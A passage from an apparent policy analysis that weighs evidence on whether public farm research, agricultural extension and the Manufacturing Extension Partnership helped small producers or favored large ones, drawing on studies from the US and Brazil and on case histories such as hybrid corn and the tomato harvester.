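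Federal funding, though, depends partly on farm population under the Smith-Lever formula, so a state that keeps its farmers also keeps its funding. Federal money is also a shrinking share of the total. USDA Economic Research Service's *Extension Faces Challenges Entering Its Second Century* reports that about 60 percent of funding came from within the states in the early 1970s and nearly 80 percent in 2007–2012. If states that get more federal money also add more of their own, a study of federal spending will attribute the effects of state money to federal money.

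If Cochrane's treadmill applies, the national total could also be well below 137,700, because a comparison of states leaves out the losses that one state's extra crops cause farmers in other states.

### Why research and extension spending are hard to separate

The figure of 137,700 farmers covers the combined effect of extension and the research behind it. In their brief, Goetz and Davlasheridze write that these farmers would have left farming without "the Extension and associated research programs", and their projection for the extra $100 assumes that research, state and local money all rise together. They could hardly have separated the two effects, because the same colleges receive both kinds of money and extension agents would have nothing new to teach without research.

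The effects of research and extension are hard to separate when states spend on both in similar proportions. Suppose every state spends $2 on research for each $1 on extension, and states keep 10 more farmers for every extra $1 million they spend on extension. The data would fit equally well if each $1 million of extension kept 10 farmers and research kept none, if each $1 million of research kept 5 and extension kept none, or if the effects were any mixture of the two. Real states do not spend in such exact proportions, but the closer they come, the more the estimates depend on a few states with unusual ratios.

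Research and extension also change each other's value. In Huffman and Evenson's productivity equations, more research made extension more useful for crops but less useful for livestock. The effect of extension therefore depends on how much research the agents have to draw on.

Timing makes this worse. Huffman and Evenson assumed that the effect of research lasts 33 years, rising for 7, staying level for 6 and fading over 20, and that the effect of extension lasts three years, with half of it in the first. These are reasonable guesses, but they affect which activity gets the credit. An extension agent in 1985 might have taught a method that a research station developed in 1965. A study that compares exits in 1985 with recent spending would credit the agent, and might find that research had no effect.

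In a study of farmer exits, Lusk reports that research spending was associated with higher farm profits but not with the number of farmers. Lusk cautions that research usually takes a long time to pay off, so the study may have missed a later effect. The finding is therefore weak evidence that research does not affect the number of farmers.

A state's extension budget also pays for things like 4-H clubs, so it is a poor measure of how much advice farmers get. Goetz acknowledged in Penn State's *Land grant university programs helped keep farmers farm* that the study assumes only farmers benefit from extension, which isn't true.

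### Distance from a research station

Congress funded research stations in 1887 but extension agents only in 1914, which offers one way around the problem. In between, farmers learned what a station had found by taking a short course at the college or hearing its scientists lecture, which was easier for those who lived nearby. *Private Gains from Public University Research* (Kantor and Whalley, 2012), a draft marked very preliminary, uses this gap to study 862 counties from 1870 to 1930.

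Stations usually opened at existing colleges, so nobody chose the sites because nearby farms were about to improve. Kantor and Whalley compared how crop revenue per acre changed in counties near to and far from a station. After adjusting for differences in 1870, they found that near and far counties followed similar trends before the stations opened. Afterward, crop productivity was about 2.5 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of distance from a station. The gap was about 3 percent in 1890 and 4 percent in 1900 and 1910. By 1920 it was too small to distinguish from chance. In their 2019 article, they found that being near a station raised land productivity for about 20 years.

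Kantor and Whalley wrote in the draft that extension "largely undid" the advantage of living near a station, but their estimates support a weaker claim. In the full sample, the penalty for distance shrank by about a third after 1914, a change that could easily be due to chance. In states that had no station before the Hatch Act, where the federal money made the biggest difference, the penalty shrank by half, and that change is statistically significant.

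It is also unclear how much of the narrowing the agents caused. Nearly every county had an agent by 1920, so there is no group of counties without agents to compare. Cars, telephones and the First World War's demand for grain arrived at about the same time, and any of them could have helped remote farms catch up. One finding in the draft does suggest that the agents helped. The catching up after 1914 was stronger in counties without a library and in counties where fewer people could read, as one would expect if agents were reaching people whom written advice had missed. Kantor and Whalley do not make much of this finding.

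The draft leaves out the South because extension began there earlier, to fight an insect that was destroying cotton. So the results do not cover the region where most Black farmers lived, or any region where extension had to work around segregation. They also do not show who gained within a county. Extension could have closed the gap between near and far counties while helping mainly the biggest farms in each.

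### Brazil's research laboratories

Brazil provides a modern test on a much larger scale. In 1973, its government founded Embrapa, a public corporation that develops farm technology, and spread its laboratories around the country. *Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (Akerman, Moscona and colleagues, 2026) uses Brazil's agricultural censuses from 1960 to 2017 to study the effects on farming.

Farm technology often works only in the climate and soil it was developed for. Akerman and colleagues therefore measured how similar each municipality was to the places with laboratories, using nine characteristics such as rainfall, temperature and soil acidity. Each new laboratory made the available research more relevant to every municipality with similar conditions, including some more than a thousand miles away. They checked whether productivity rose faster in those municipalities than in others.

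A typical (one standard deviation) difference in exposure raised the value of output per acre by 12 percent. The result holds without the municipalities within 100 kilometers of a laboratory, so local advice or new roads probably don't explain it. Output rose for the crops that Embrapa worked on, such as beans, maize and soy, but not for others, such as coffee and sugarcane. When the researchers assigned the laboratories random dates and places, they almost never found so large an effect. This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the American studies of whole states provides.

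The national estimate is less certain. Akerman and colleagues estimate that Embrapa raised Brazil's farm productivity by 110 percent, about 39 percent of all the growth between 1970 and 2010, and returned $17 for every dollar spent. Comparing municipalities shows only that some gained more than others, so the national total depends on a model of how productivity would have developed without Embrapa. That model leaves out most nationwide effects on prices, including any that would hurt farmers elsewhere in Brazil.

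The location of Embrapa's laboratories mattered as much as its spending. In the model, putting the whole budget into one laboratory in Rio de Janeiro, where Brazilian farm research was already concentrated, would have produced a gain of 31 percent. A single laboratory in an average location would have produced less than half of the actual gain. The previous version of the paper, Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2025), also attributes more than half of the gain to spreading the laboratories out.

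Akerman and colleagues also found that exposure to Embrapa had no significant effect on the average size of farms in a municipality. It slightly reduced the Gini index of farmland, which is 0 when all farms are the same size and approaches 1 when a single farm has nearly all the land. The amount of exposure that raised productivity by 12 percent lowered the index by less than 0.01. Municipalities where farms were initially small gained about as much as the rest.

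So public research greatly raised output without favoring large farms, at least within municipalities. But the comparison would miss any consolidation that Embrapa caused nationwide, for instance if cheaper soybeans pushed out small growers in every municipality. The Gini index also leaves out people who work on farms but have no land. Exposure to Embrapa raised the number of farm workers much less than it raised spending on seed, fertilizer and chemicals. It also raised the price of land, so some of the gain went to whoever owned land when the laboratories opened, as Levins would predict.

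Embrapa kept little of the gains. It earns royalties and sells some products, but its revenue in a typical year does not cover its running costs. Unlike Monsanto with its cotton gene, Embrapa was a public developer and could leave the gains with others. The closest equivalent in AI would be a public laboratory that builds models for users whom commercial developers serve badly.

### Whether the findings conflict

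| Study | Public activity | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues, U.S. states, 1915–73 | Research spending and staff | Farm size, share of large farms | Larger farms |
| Huffman and Evenson, 42 states, 1950–82 | Research, extension and schooling | Land, machinery and animals per farm | 17% larger farms |
| Goetz and Davlasheridze, 50 states, 1983–2010 | Extension, with the research behind it | Net change in number of farmers | 137,700 more farmers |
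| Kantor and Whalley, 862 counties, 1870–1930 | Stations, then extension agents | Crop revenue per acre | Gains near stations, which faded |
| Akerman and colleagues, Brazil, 1960–2017 | Research laboratories | Output per acre, farm size, land inequality | Much higher output, similar farm sizes |

Kantor and Whalley study a gap between places rather than between large and small farms, so their results do not contradict the other studies here. The Brazilian study does conflict with Busch and colleagues on whether public research makes farms bigger. The two cover different countries and periods, but the Brazilian study is far better at ruling out other causes. Its results weaken the case that public research enlarges farms wherever governments fund it.

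The findings on extension are harder to reconcile. Huffman and Evenson's figures imply that livestock agents made farms bigger, while Goetz and Davlasheridze find that extension kept farmers from leaving. Both can be true in the same period because Huffman and Evenson's measure of farm size includes machinery and animals, so the average farm can grow without anyone selling land. If they had measured size in acres, the two findings would be hard to reconcile, since total farmland changes slowly and larger farms would mean fewer of them. Huffman and Evenson also measure extension more narrowly, counting the days that agents spent on particular farm products, whereas Goetz and Davlasheridze use whole budgets.

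The periods differ as well. Pardey and Alston (2024) argue that American agriculture had largely finished its structural transformation by 1980. Before then, millions of families were leaving farms that could no longer support them, and advice that helped one farmer expand may have helped push another out. Most of those families had left by 1983. Extension may have had a different effect on the farmers who remained, many of whom had jobs in town and farmed part-time.

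Farming can also become more concentrated even as extension keeps farmers in business. Many small American farms are hobby farms or places where people like to live, and each counts as much in the number of farmers as a business with thousands of acres. According to USDA figures quoted by Alston and Pardey, farms with at least $1 million in sales, adjusted for prices, produced 31 percent of American farm output in 1991 and 51 percent in 2015. Most of that shift happened while extension was, by Goetz and Davlasheridze's estimate, keeping about 5,000 farmers a year from leaving.

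## Case histories of farm technologies and the farmers served

State-level totals of spending and farm size don't show who invented a seed or machine, who sold it, or which farmers could use it. Researchers have traced these steps for hybrid corn, the tomato harvester, the dairy hormone rbST, and the wheat and rice of the Green Revolution. Public institutions were involved in all four, but private companies sold some of them and nobody owned others.

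### Hybrid corn

Corn farmers used to save the best ears of each harvest and plant the kernels the next spring. In 1908 two breeders, George Shull and Edward East, separately reported that crossing two inbred lines of corn produced hybrids that outyielded ordinary corn. The inbred parents bore so little seed that the method cost too much to use. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (Sutch 2011) recounts how Donald Jones solved this in 1918 by crossing two of these hybrids with each other.

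Hybrid vigor fades after one generation, so replanted hybrid grain produces a much poorer crop and farmers have to buy new seed every year. Seed companies can also keep the parent lines secret. Fuglie and MacDonald explain that this let companies profit from breeding corn when the law did not protect new crop varieties.

Before the 1930s, most seed sellers were small family firms that could not afford their own research, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*. Public money supported the early work on hybrid corn, and commercial companies later took it over. In 1926, Henry A. Wallace, the editor of an Iowa farm paper, founded Pioneer Hi-Bred, which grew into the largest of these companies. He became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933.

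Early hybrid corn was a poor buy for farmers. In field trials that Iowa's experiment station ran from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded about 9 percent more than ordinary corn. On an average Iowa farm, that was about 3.6 extra bushels an acre, worth $1.14 at the 1932 price of 32 cents a bushel, while the seed cost about $2 an acre. The economist Zvi Griliches had attributed the spread of hybrid corn to a yield advantage of 15 to 20 percent from the start, but Sutch points out that none of his sources covered the early 1930s.

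Sutch attributes the early adoption of hybrid corn to salesmanship and the weather. Pioneer's salesmen gave one farmer on each lane enough seed for half his field, with no upfront charge, and took half of the extra crop as payment. The USDA, under Wallace, devoted its 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding, with a headline about corn yields up to 35 percent higher. That summer a severe drought struck the western Corn Belt, and on many Iowa farms the hybrids yielded about twice as much as the corn next to them. Demand jumped in 1937, and the seed companies spent the income on breeding better hybrids, which then paid off in normal years as well.

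The part about the government's campaign is the weakest, because the yearbook and the drought came in the same year and few farmers had switched before then. Still, the USDA was promoting a product that farmers would have to keep buying, and its head had founded a company to sell it.

Hybrid corn covered 0.1 percent of American corn acreage in 1933 and 96 percent in 1960. In Iowa the change took little more than ten years, though some farmers were using hybrid seed a decade before others, as Ryan and Gross found in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*.

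About 190 companies sold hybrid seed in the 1930s. By 1973, when legal protection for seed varieties was only three years old, the four largest had about 60 percent of the market. Over the next decade their combined share slipped by a few points, but Pioneer's share rose from 24 to 38 percent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose from 1,171 to 1,604. Patents therefore cannot be the whole reason that a few companies came to dominate corn seed, since a company could protect its product in this crop through biology alone.

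Hybrid corn's effect on the number of farms, which was falling for most of this period, is much harder to determine. Any farm could buy the seed, but the full yield required heavy fertilizer and dense planting. Dense planting left no room between the rows for a horse, so the farmer also needed a tractor. Sutch thinks nobody can separate how much the seed, the fertilizer and the tractor each raised yields. Nor can anyone separate how much each contributed to the loss of farms.

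### The tomato harvester

From 1942, the Bracero Program brought Mexican workers to American farms, where they picked California's tomatoes at low wages. When the program seemed likely to end, engineers at the University of California helped bring to market a machine that harvested tomatoes for canning. The machine crushed ordinary tomatoes, so breeders developed varieties with thick, tough skins.

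The studies that the National Research Council reviewed agree that the number of farms growing canning tomatoes fell afterward and the remaining growers got larger. Fresh tomato growers, who mostly did not use the machine, saw little change. This comparison is the best causal evidence in the four histories. Both groups lost their Mexican workers, so the labor shortage alone cannot explain why only one consolidated. The comparison is imperfect because canning tomatoes go to a few large processors, which may have preferred large suppliers anyway.

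Small growers dropped out largely because of the price of the tomato harvester. It cost about $23,000 in the early 1970s, when 87 percent of American farms sold less than $20,000 of produce a year. Canned tomatoes became cheaper, and many pickers lost their jobs.

The council concluded that the university contributed "directly and decisively" to larger tomato farms, but it did not hold the public sector fully responsible. It also thought the case was unusual, because public institutions spent little on farm machinery in the 1960s and private firms developed most of it.

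### The dairy hormone

In the 1980s, companies including Monsanto and Genentech learned to use genetically altered bacteria to make rbST, a copy of a hormone that cows produce naturally. They did most of the development. University scientists tested the hormone on college herds, and extension agents later encouraged farmers to use it.

More than 70 percent of farmers with 200 or more cows used the hormone rbST, compared with about 4 percent of those with fewer than 50, according to a 1999 study by Wisconsin researchers that the National Research Council cites. Small dairies could also buy rbST by the dose, but a cow on it gives much more milk only if she eats high-quality feed in the right proportions, and almost only large dairies had the equipment to mix such feed. Teaching a farmer with 40 cows about the hormone would not have addressed the lack of this equipment.

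The hormone probably did little to create large dairies. It went on sale in 1994, long after privately developed milking machines and milking parlors had made bigger herds practical, and when dairies with hundreds or thousands of cows were already spreading in California and the Southwest. The adoption figures also don't show how much money the hormone made for the farms that used it. They are strong evidence only that a technology can come in small doses, be promoted by the extension service, and still mostly fail to reach small farms.

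### Green Revolution wheat and rice

International research centers bred the short wheat varieties that began the Green Revolution, and farmers in India and Pakistan planted them from the mid-1960s. Governments and foundations paid for the centers, which shared their varieties freely. Output per hectare typically at least doubled within two to five years. The breeder Norman Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Rice followed a similar path in Asia.

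Farms in South Asia grew larger over the same years, and more rural families lost their land. Critics blamed the new seed and reported similar effects from rice elsewhere in Asia and maize in Latin America. Its defenders, such as Vernon Ruttan, answered that the benefits of cheaper and more reliable food outweighed the harm from changes in landholding. The dispute was still going on when the National Research Council reviewed it in 2002.

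The two sides of the debate over the Green Revolution are partly measuring different things. A landless family buys most of its grain, so it gains when the price falls, even if it lost its land because of the same technology. The Green Revolution could therefore look like a great success judged by how much poor families eat, even though it would look very harmful judged by how many families are landless.

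Small farms usually caught up within a few years, which weakens the critics' simplest explanation, that small farmers could not use the seed. The seed may instead have led tenants to lose land. Once a field could produce twice as much, its owner had more reason to farm it himself than to leave it to a tenant. If so, land ownership and political power in the village mattered more than the ability to buy seed, and in much of South Asia a few families held most of the land and power.

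Landlessness could also have risen without the new seed, because a growing population was dividing the same land among more heirs. Comparing figures from before and after the seed arrived cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of population growth.

### What would have happened without the public part

These histories are good at explaining how a technology favored some producers. The small dairies lacked feed equipment, and the small tomato growers could not afford the machine. A statistical study of state budgets would not show either fact. But to say that a public program caused an industry to concentrate, one must also know how the industry would have looked without the program, and a single history usually cannot show that.

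California canners still needed their tomatoes picked after the Mexican workers left. Without the university's harvester, a machinery company might have built one a few years later, so the university would only have sped up consolidation. Alternatively, the canners might have bought their tomatoes in Mexico. In that case the university kept the industry in California, and the growers who quit might have lost their market anyway.

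Griliches and Sutch disagree about whether hybrid corn was clearly better from the start. If it was, farmers would have found out with or without Wallace. If it was a bad buy until the drought, something had to keep the seed companies going until 1936, and the government's promotion may have been part of it. The companies selling rbST had enough money at stake to do their own testing.

Green Revolution wheat is probably the strongest case that public work was indispensable. Farmers can replant seed from their own harvest, so a private company would have sold it to each farmer only once. Companies would therefore have been unlikely to breed it on the same scale.

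The choice of cases is also a problem, because people write histories of technologies that changed an industry dramatically and rarely of small improvements, such as a slightly better oat variety. Four famous cases are therefore weak evidence of how often public research has this effect, and the council judged that even the best-studied ones did not settle the matter.

### Hightower's charge

Jim Hightower turned the tomato harvester into a symbol while working for the Agribusiness Accountability Project, a Washington advocacy group. In *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times*, Hightower (1972) charged that the land-grant colleges, their experiment stations and the extension service had worked almost entirely for large corporations. He called the people leaving the countryside "the waste products of an agricultural revolution designed within the land grant complex".

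As evidence of what the colleges studied, Hightower reported that state experiment stations spent 1,129 scientist-years on making crops more productive and 18 on raising rural incomes in fiscal 1969. He also described how companies benefited from public discoveries. Iowa State University discovered and patented the use of DES, a growth hormone for cattle, and gave Eli Lilly an exclusive license. Lilly sold about $60 million of it, and the university received $2.9 million, or about 5 percent of sales. Hightower warned that DES caused cancer.

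The extension service, he wrote, did more than half of its work for the quarter of farmers who sold over $10,000 a year, so those farmers each got, on average, at least three times as much help as the others. But they also grew most of the country's food, while the smallest half of farms made 7.8 percent of sales. Agents probably gave small farms more help per dollar of output than large ones. Whether giving more help to each high-selling farm was favoritism depends on whether extension exists to raise output or to help people, and Congress had asked for both.

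Hightower's argument is weakest where it links the colleges' work to rural decline. He lists three million lost farms, boarded-up shops and rural counties without doctors, but does not try to separate the effects of the colleges from those of better wages in the cities.

### The economists' reply

Land-grant administrators answered that most of their technologies were scale-neutral. Economists replied that Hightower had overlooked the gains to consumers. Competition among farmers lowers food prices until consumers get most of the benefit, and poor families gain the most relative to their income because they spend a larger share of it on food.

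In *Discussion* (1973), Luther Tweeten of Oklahoma State, a land-grant university, estimated which income groups gained from public spending on farm research and education. He took the $1.6 billion in taxes that paid for farm research, extension, vocational agriculture and farm children's schooling in 1961 and calculated how much each income group had paid. He then assumed that the benefits were also worth $1.6 billion and divided them according to what each group spent on food from farms. A ratio of benefits to taxes above 1 means that a group received more than it paid.

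| Family income after tax, 1961 | Taxes paid per family | Benefits per family | Benefit-to-tax ratio | Ratio for research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3,000 | $10.89 | $16.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| $3,000–3,999 | $19.77 | $24.37 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| $4,000–4,999 | $24.25 | $28.67 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| $5,000–5,999 | $29.48 | $32.98 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| $6,000–7,499 | $34.80 | $35.56 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| $7,500–9,999 | $42.79 | $39.00 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
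| $10,000–14,999 | $57.70 | $43.87 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $15,000 and over | $127.74 | $48.46 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

About three quarters of the $1.6 billion went to ordinary schools, so the fourth column is weak evidence about extension. Applying Tweeten's method to the $161 million spent on extension gives a ratio of about 1.8 for the poorest families and 0.3 for the richest.

The true benefits were larger than the table shows, since Tweeten put the return on farm research at about 50 percent a year. The poor come out ahead mainly because they paid so little tax; in dollars, the richest families gained almost three times as much from cheaper food as the poorest. Government spending as a whole favored the poor more than farm research did, with ratios from 3.3 down to 0.4.

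The result depends on the assumption that consumers received all the gains. Tweeten defended this assumption by arguing that even efficient farmers cannot keep extra profits, and that subsidies, farm consolidation and growing cities explained the rise in land prices. The assumption is a reasonable first guess for public seed but a poor one for a patented product such as Monsanto's cotton. Eli Lilly presumably profited from DES too.

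The table also doesn't count lost livelihoods. If a poor family had to give up its farm because of a new machine, Tweeten's method would still count the family as about $6 a year better off, because its food got cheaper.

Hightower and Tweeten could therefore both be right. The National Research Council later came close to combining their views. It expected consumers to end up with most of the gains unless someone had a monopoly, and the largest, lowest-cost producers to keep most of the gains that stayed in farming.

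Small farmers gave Hightower's campaign little support, although it claimed to speak for them. By about 1990, activists had mostly turned to fighting genetically engineered crops or promoting local food. The farmers' lack of support is weak evidence against the charge, because those whom new technology had hurt most were no longer farming, and those who remained had often done well enough out of it.

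### Which farmers the agents reached

Rural sociologists at the land-grant colleges studied who adopted new methods, partly to help extension agents. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, an extension bulletin by Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues from around 1960, summarized the research. It grouped farmers by how soon they took up a new practice. The first one in forty were "innovators", the next one in eight were "early adopters", and about one in six were in the last group. The innovators had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling. In one study, the last group averaged 55 years of age, and the first two groups averaged 38.

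Early adopters had the most contact with their county extension agent. Innovators often heard about new methods before the agent did, because they traveled widely and knew scientists personally. The last farmers to adopt averaged 1.35 contacts with extension a year, mostly through newspaper articles or radio programs.

Agents counted on new ideas spreading as farmers copied more successful neighbors. Most farmers did learn this way, and they relied on neighbors more than on anyone else when deciding whether to try something. But on Cochrane's treadmill, farmers who wait to copy their neighbors adopt too late to earn the extra profits that early adopters make before prices fall.

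Without a deliberate effort to reach others, free advice went mostly to farmers who were already ahead. This doesn't prove that agents chose to neglect poor farmers. Farmers who like new ideas seek out advisers, and some of the last to adopt distrusted scientists and hated debt. An agent with a whole county to cover would naturally spend his time with people who called him.

Agents' ties to the Farm Bureau had a similar effect. Farm bureaus began as county associations that sponsored an agent and often helped pay for him. They grew into the American Farm Bureau Federation, which Hightower described as the country's largest, most powerful and most affluent farm organization. He doubted that a service allied with it could ever help solve rural poverty. Some bureaus also had business interests. The seed company DeKalb, one of Pioneer's main rivals in hybrid corn, grew out of a county farm bureau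 in Illinois.

### New Deal crop payments

In 1933 the Roosevelt administration began paying farmers to plant less in order to raise crop prices. The USDA had agents in most farm counties, and in the first years they did much of the work of explaining the contracts and enrolling farmers. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace preferred to work through existing farm institutions. *Recovering the Agricultural New Deal* describes how his deputy, Rexford Tugwell, distrusted those institutions, including the Extension Service.

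According to *The Butz Stops Here* (Rosenberg and Stucki 2017), government payments rose from 3 percent of net farm income in 1929 to 31 percent in 1940, and most of the money went to large farms. An aide to Wallace later called the agency in charge "militantly for the larger farmers". Landowners who agreed to plant less needed fewer tenants, and some used their payments to get rid of them. Between 1930 and 1945, the number of tenants and sharecroppers fell by 37 percent among white farmers and 32 percent among Black farmers.

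*Recovering the Agricultural New Deal* argues that the wider program did not serve only the rich, citing its work on soil conservation, resettlement and farm labor camps, but accepts that criticism of the cotton payments. Cotton was the main crop in the region where most sharecroppers lived.

The harm here came more from the payments, which went to whoever controlled the land, than from any advice. But the agents who taught farming also recruited for a program that rewarded landowners for doing without tenants, so sharecroppers had good reason not to see the agents as their advisers.

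### Black farmers

The number of Black farmers in the United States fell by about 90 percent between 1920, when there were about 925,000, and 1970. For part of that time, the USDA's local staff treated them systematically worse than white farmers. Rosenberg and Stucki report that officials across the South withheld operating loans from Black farmers and denied them permission to plant subsidized crops, while giving white farmers money and expert help. White landowners dominated the elected committees that allocated planting rights in each county. Black farmers who owned land were targeted because they could support the civil rights movement without fear of eviction.

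Most of this evidence concerns loans and planting rights, which were not the extension service's responsibility, so it does not show how much of the damage came from unequal advice. There is less evidence on extension itself, but it points the same way. Southern states kept their Black agents in a separate and much smaller service until the 1960s. In 1972 Hightower wrote that extension's civil rights record came "close to being the worst in government", and that plaintiffs in three states had sued it for discrimination in hiring and service.

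In 1971, the USDA gave $76.8 million to land-grant colleges in the 16 states that had both a white and a Black one. The white colleges got 99.5 percent of it. The Black colleges got the remaining $384,000, an average of about $24,000 a state, to do research and teaching for the farmers with the least money and land.

Between 1959 and 1969, the number of Black farmers fell by more than two thirds, almost three times the rate for white farmers. The mechanical cotton picker and better wages in northern cities would have moved many families off the land in any case. White farmers faced the same machines and the same crop prices, but more of them owned their land and could get a loan.

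## Matched comparisons of factories that received public advice

Factories allow a closer test of public advice than the histories of farm technologies do. Every five years the US Census Bureau collects data on the output and workforce of nearly every American factory, so economists can compare those that public advisers helped with the rest.

### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

In 1988, when American manufacturers faced stiff new foreign competition, Congress created the first three centers of what became the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP). By 1997 the network covered all 50 states. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, oversees the network, and nonprofits, universities and state agencies run the centers.

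The policy researcher Philip Shapira wrote in *Extending Manufacturing Extension* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998) that larger companies had made most of the recent gains in manufacturing, while wages and output per worker at small plants were falling further behind. The MEP therefore began with the aim of helping small producers catch up with large ones, much like today's proposals for an AI extension service.

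Congress first expected the centers to pass on advanced technology from federal laboratories. The centers' staff soon found that small companies mostly needed proven equipment and help with training, management and marketing. One of Shapira's success stories is a machine shop in western New York with 14 employees and a floor cluttered with machinery and scrap. Advisers redesigned the layout on a computer and suggested better procedures, and the shop cut its costs and delivered faster. Most projects brought smaller improvements.

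The program is small relative to the number of manufacturers it could serve. Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance*, put the whole system's budget at about $300 million a year, with a third from the federal government and the rest from states, client fees and other sources. The centers served 7,000 to 8,000 clients a year, or about 2 percent of the some 380,000 industrial companies with fewer than 500 employees that Shapira counted. Youtie (2013), in *An Evaluation of the MEP*, cites a consultants' study that found the program reached 10 percent of manufacturers but gave only 2 percent in-depth help. The budget works out at roughly $40,000 per client, so helping every small manufacturer once would cost about $15 billion.

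The smallest plants are also the least likely to get help. According to Lipscomb and colleagues, 31 percent of clients had fewer than 20 workers, compared with 70 percent of other plants. Client fees are probably part of the reason. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2011 that 80 percent of centers were very or somewhat likely to favor projects that brought in revenue from larger clients. But a study of Pennsylvania's centers found that clients' credit ratings were no better than those of similar companies, so those centers were not simply picking the safest firms.

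### How the matching works

A center's records give each client's name and address. Researchers remove punctuation, treat "St." and "Street" as the same, and search the Census Bureau's list of businesses for the closest match. They then use the match to find the plant's Census returns, which show its workforce, sales and value added (sales minus the cost of materials and parts). This lets them compare clients' growth with the growth of plants that did not use the program over the same years. Most researchers measure productivity as value added per worker.

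Selection bias is the main problem, because companies choose whether to call an adviser. An ambitious owner may call because business is growing and she wants to expand, while another may call because he has just lost his biggest customer. The first plant would have done well without advice and the second badly, so a simple comparison will make the advice look better than it is if more callers are like the first owner, and worse if more are like the second. Large databases do not help, because the Census doesn't record why a company asked for advice.

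### Jarmin's study of eight centers

*Measuring the Impact of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership* (Jarmin 1996) covers eight centers in two states between 1987 and 1992. Jarmin, a Census Bureau economist, matched 71 percent of their 3,972 clients to census records and kept only plants that appeared in the 1982, 1987 and 1992 censuses. This left 1,559 clients and 15,982 other plants. Clients averaged 170 workers, compared with 72 at the other plants, and their sales had grown faster in the five years before they received advice.

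Jarmin tried to correct for selection by first estimating how likely each plant was to become a client, partly from whether its metropolitan area had a center. He then used that estimate to adjust the comparison of growth. This works only if being near a center affects a plant's growth through the advice alone. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, officials put centers in cities where manufacturing was already recovering.

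Without the correction, clients' sales grew 10 to 12 percent more than other plants' over the five years. With it, the estimates ranged from −1.5 to 9.3 percent, and nearly all could have been due to chance. Clients' productivity, measured as value added per worker, grew about 5 percent more in the simple comparison, and most of the corrected estimates were higher, up to 14.4 percent. The published version, *Evaluating the impact of manufacturing extension on productivity growth* (Jarmin, 1999), gives a range of 3.4 to 16 percent.

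The low end of that range is easier to believe. The largest estimates come from predicting how clients would have grown without help, so they depend most on the assumption about location. But clients may have been lagging in productivity when they asked for help, in which case a simple comparison would understate the gain. Jarmin did not measure the program's cost or its effects on plants that were not clients.

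If productivity rose and sales did not, the advice helped plants make the same goods with less labor or material, and their share of the industry's sales would not have changed.

### The national studies

The MEP had only a few centers during Jarmin's period. *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance* (Ordowich, Cheney and colleagues, 2012) repeated his analysis for 1997–2002, when the MEP covered the whole country. Program records for those years list about 47,000 projects and events at some 20,000 plants. Jarmin's correction for selection no longer worked because most plants now had a center nearby, so location was a poor predictor of which plants became clients.

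Ordowich and colleagues called their results inconclusive. By one method, clients' productivity grew faster than other plants', and by another it grew more slowly. Clients' higher starting point may explain the conflict. In 1997 they produced about 20 percent more value added per worker than other plants, and some of them were probably having an unusually good year. The negative result came from comparing how much each group's productivity changed. As those clients returned to normal, the advice would have looked harmful. The positive result came from comparing clients with plants that had started at the same level. A non-client at that level was even more likely to be having an unusually good year, so it would have fallen back further and made the clients look successful. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two.

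Lipscomb and colleagues extended the work to 2007. NIST commissioned their study, and coauthor Jan Youtie works at the Georgia Tech institute that runs Georgia's center. They used both methods for 2002–2007 and found an overall effect close to zero with each. The table shows how much faster or slower clients' value added per worker grew over five years. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

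| Workers at the plant | 1997–2002, plants with the same starting productivity | 2002–2007, plants with the same starting productivity | 2002–2007, change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | +1.9%* | −1.4% | +1.1% |
| 1–19 | +5.3%* | +3.4% | +3.0% |
| 20–99 | +1.2% | −0.6% | +0.3% |
| 100–249 | −1.2% | −7.7%* | −6.3%* |
| 250–499 | +0.4% | −7.2%* | −7.2% |
| 500 or more | −0.2% | +1.0% | +0.2% |

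Lipscomb and colleagues emphasize the gains for the smallest plants and write that these are statistically significant whichever model they use, but only the 1997–2002 estimate passes the usual test of significance. The 3.4 percent estimate just misses, and the 3.0 percent estimate falls well short. Still, all three estimates are positive, and Ordowich and colleagues also found gains for smaller plants with both of their methods. A modest benefit for small plants is plausible, and it fits the idea that they have few other sources of advice.

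The 7 percent loss at mid-sized plants is harder to explain. Advisers probably did not do that much damage. It is more likely that plants with 200 workers often called for help when they were in trouble. Lipscomb and colleagues suggest that other factors at larger manufacturers could hide the effect of advice, but that would produce a result near zero. If selection bias produced the 7 percent loss, it could also have produced the 3 percent gain at another size of plant, for instance if the 12-person shops that called were mostly the ambitious ones.

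The matching was also much less complete than Jarmin's. Only about 7,500 of 38,067 clients, or 20 percent, could be matched with confidence. Most of the other 30,000 ended up in the comparison group, among plants that supposedly got no help, which makes any difference between the groups look smaller. Lipscomb and colleagues mention this as a reason the true gains may be larger. The problem hardly matters for small plants, because unmatched clients made up only about 5 percent of their comparison group. Among plants with 100 to 249 workers, the share could be as high as 30 percent, based on a rough calculation from their figures. Correcting for that would make the apparent losses at these plants larger.

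Plants that got help mainly with engineering or business services, which tend to raise sales, had significant productivity gains, but plants that got help mainly with cutting costs, including help with information technology, did not.

### Whether advice keeps plants open

Lipscomb and colleagues also found that clients were 18 percent less likely than other plants to close at any given time between 1997 and 2007. In a different model, clients' odds of closing were about 42 percent lower. The benefit appeared only in 2002–2007, not in 1997–2002, which included a manufacturing recession, when plants presumably needed help the most.

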